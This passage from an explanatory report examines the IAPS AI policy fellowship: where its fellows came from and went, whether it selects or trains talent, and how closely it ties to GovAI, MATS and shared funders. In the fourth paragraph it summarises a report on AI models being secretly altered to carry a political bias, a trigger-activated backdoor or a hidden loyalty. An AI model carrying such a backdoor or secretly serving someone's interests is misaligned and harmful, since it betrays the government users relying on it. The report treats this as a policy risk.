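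After the fellowship, Tao Burga took a research post at New York University and a non-resident fellowship at IFP, where he now works on export controls. His IFP profile lists the think tank's March 2025 advice to the White House, which proposed location safeguards for chips. It also lists an analysis of selling Hopper chips to China, published the day before Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there.

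Burga would probably have gone into AI policy without IAPS, but the fellowship may well be why he specialised in chips. The fellowship also gives the institute's ideas a possible route into the White House, through IFP's comments. Nobody has shown that he brought the location proposal to IFP, which could have got it from many other people.

Before he joined in 2025, Dave Banerjee had studied compute governance as a summer fellow at GovAI and researched how much it costs to hack an Nvidia H100. During his fellowship he wrote IAPS's *AI Integrity*, on the danger that somebody could secretly alter an AI model that the government relies on. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) later used the report's three categories: a consistent political bias, a backdoor that makes a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, and a secret loyalty that leads a model to serve someone's interests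 whenever it can.

Banerjee is now a researcher at IAPS and writes for The Substrate, the newsletter of its compute policy team. IAPS's brief on remote access took its estimate of rented chips from The Substrate, so IAPS was relying on its own team. The fellowship looks more like a route to a job for Banerjee than an introduction to the subject. The same may be true of Avellar, who had worked on evasion of chip export controls at Pivotal Research before she became a fellow.

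Sumaya Nur Adan was advising the British government on AI risk when she joined the fellowship in 2024. Her project was about the network of AI safety institutes that several governments had set up. Shortly before the network met in San Francisco that November, she asked in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* what it should work on and who should belong to it. She later co-founded the Center for AI Security and Access and began a doctorate in computer science at Oxford. She had also been a GovAI summer fellow, according to the Oxford AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*.

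Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow in 2026, had led teams that set personnel policy for 1.4 million US Army soldiers and civilians. At IAPS she worked with The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, on putting state AI safety laws into practice. Her career was well established before the three-month fellowship, though the fellowship may have helped her move into AI policy.

### Where the first cohort went

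IAPS has published what every fellow in the 2024 cohort did next. The table counts each person once, by main destination, although several combined a job with their studies.

| Next step | Fellows | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and research non-profits | 7 | Three at The Future Society, and one each at RAND, GovAI, the AI Futures Project and IFP |
| University research | 1 | Adan, at Oxford |
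| Government | 1 | Already an adviser to the US cybersecurity agency |
| United Nations | 1 | Already worked there |
| Industry | 1 | Microsoft |
| IAPS staff | 0 | The government adviser also took a part-time role at IAPS |
| Undecided | 1 | Looking for a job in British AI policy |

Nobody in the cohort moved into a new government job, and Adan later left one. The programme mostly supplied other think tanks.

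All three people who joined The Future Society had done their fellowship projects there. This is some of the best evidence that the programme affects careers, because The Future Society could watch them work for three months before deciding whether to hire them. It might have found the same people by advertising, but it would have known less about them.

The later lists mostly describe what people did before the fellowship, so they can't be used for a similar count. IAPS says alumni have gone into government, industry and think tanks. But the seven employers it names in the 2027 call, including IAPS itself, are all think tanks, research centres or non-profits. On Think Tanks' *Summer 2026 IAPS AI Policy Fellowship* adds Microsoft, and mentions government without naming an agency.

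### Selection or training?

A programme that accepts one applicant in 190 will pick people who were likely to do well anyway. If most of them have good jobs a year later, the reason may be that the selectors chose well. Published profiles make the problem worse, because IAPS features only four of its roughly 70 fellows so far in its 2027 call, and a recruiter is unlikely to feature people who are still looking for work.

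GovAI's figures are more informative because they include people who left the field. About 60 per cent of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship, while most of the others are studying, in temporary posts or working on something else. But GovAI doesn't report how many similar applicants found such jobs without the fellowship. It has built a database of alumni careers and plans to use it to improve selection, among other things. If that works, the 60 per cent could rise even if the training stays the same.

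A lottery would separate the two effects. IAPS could identify more good finalists than it has places for, choose fellows from among them at random, and follow both the fellows and the other finalists for two years. If, say, 60 per cent of the fellows and 40 per cent of the others then had jobs in AI policy, the 20-point difference would be a fair estimate of what the fellowship added.

This comparison would be slow because the cohorts are small. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a researcher would need about 97 people in each group. That is more than two full cohorts of 45 fellows, plus as many rejected finalists who are willing to answer questions about their careers. IAPS could instead compare fellows who barely got in with applicants who narrowly missed out, but this would leave even fewer people to study.

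Data that is easier to collect would still help. IAPS could ask arriving fellows what other offers they had, and ask people who turn down a place what they did instead. It could also publish every alumnus's job one year and three years after the fellowship, including jobs outside AI.

Even a lottery would measure only the benefit to the fellow. The field gains nothing if a former fellow takes a job at The Future Society that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. It gains more if the job would have stayed empty, or if the fellow does it much better than the next candidate would have.

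### One network and its engineers

Critics of the Horizon Institute's fellowships worry that one circle of funders and non-profits is supplying the people who advise lawmakers on AI. IAPS's early cohorts give some support to a similar concern. Of the 27 fellows listed for 2025, seven had worked or trained at GovAI, Pivotal Research or MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The true number may be higher, since short biographies omit some experience.

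The organisations also share projects and money. Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships┋Applied Track* lists Coefficient Giving and Longview Philanthropy among the groups that have proposed work for GovAI's fellows, and Coefficient Giving funds both GovAI and IAPS. Someone could train at GovAI, take a second fellowship at IAPS and then get a job at a third organisation with the same funder. If that person later asks former colleagues about a chip bill, their opinions may be much like the person's own.

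Selection could narrow the range of views further. IAPS looks for fluency in the topics it works on and asks applicants which AI issues motivate them. These are sensible criteria for an employer, but they may favour people who already share IAPS's priorities. An applicant who thinks policymakers in Washington worry too much about advanced AI and too little about jobs or copyright might not be selected.

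The 2026 cohort looks less closed. Only three of its 28 members mention GovAI, MATS or Pivotal, and more of them come from the military, diplomacy and the civil service. IAPS's calls for applications have also appeared on general job and scholarship sites, including ones aimed at readers in India and Africa. This is the right response to the concern because it widens the pool without giving up expertise.

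The government needs technical people. IAPS has documented shortages of AI security specialists across federal agencies and the hiring rules that make them hard to recruit. It has also proposed a reserve of experts for emergencies. GovAI's director, Ben Garfinkel, also describes expertise inside government as uncomfortably scarce.

If the Chip Security Act becomes law, BIS will have to judge whether a company's method of tracking its chips can be trusted. Without its own engineers, it would have to rely heavily on Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in the answer. AI safety programmes have trained many of the people who have studied these questions, so some overlap between them and IAPS is hard to avoid.

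That is a good argument for training engineers in policy, but it applies best to fellows who go on to work for the government, and most of the first cohort went to think tanks.
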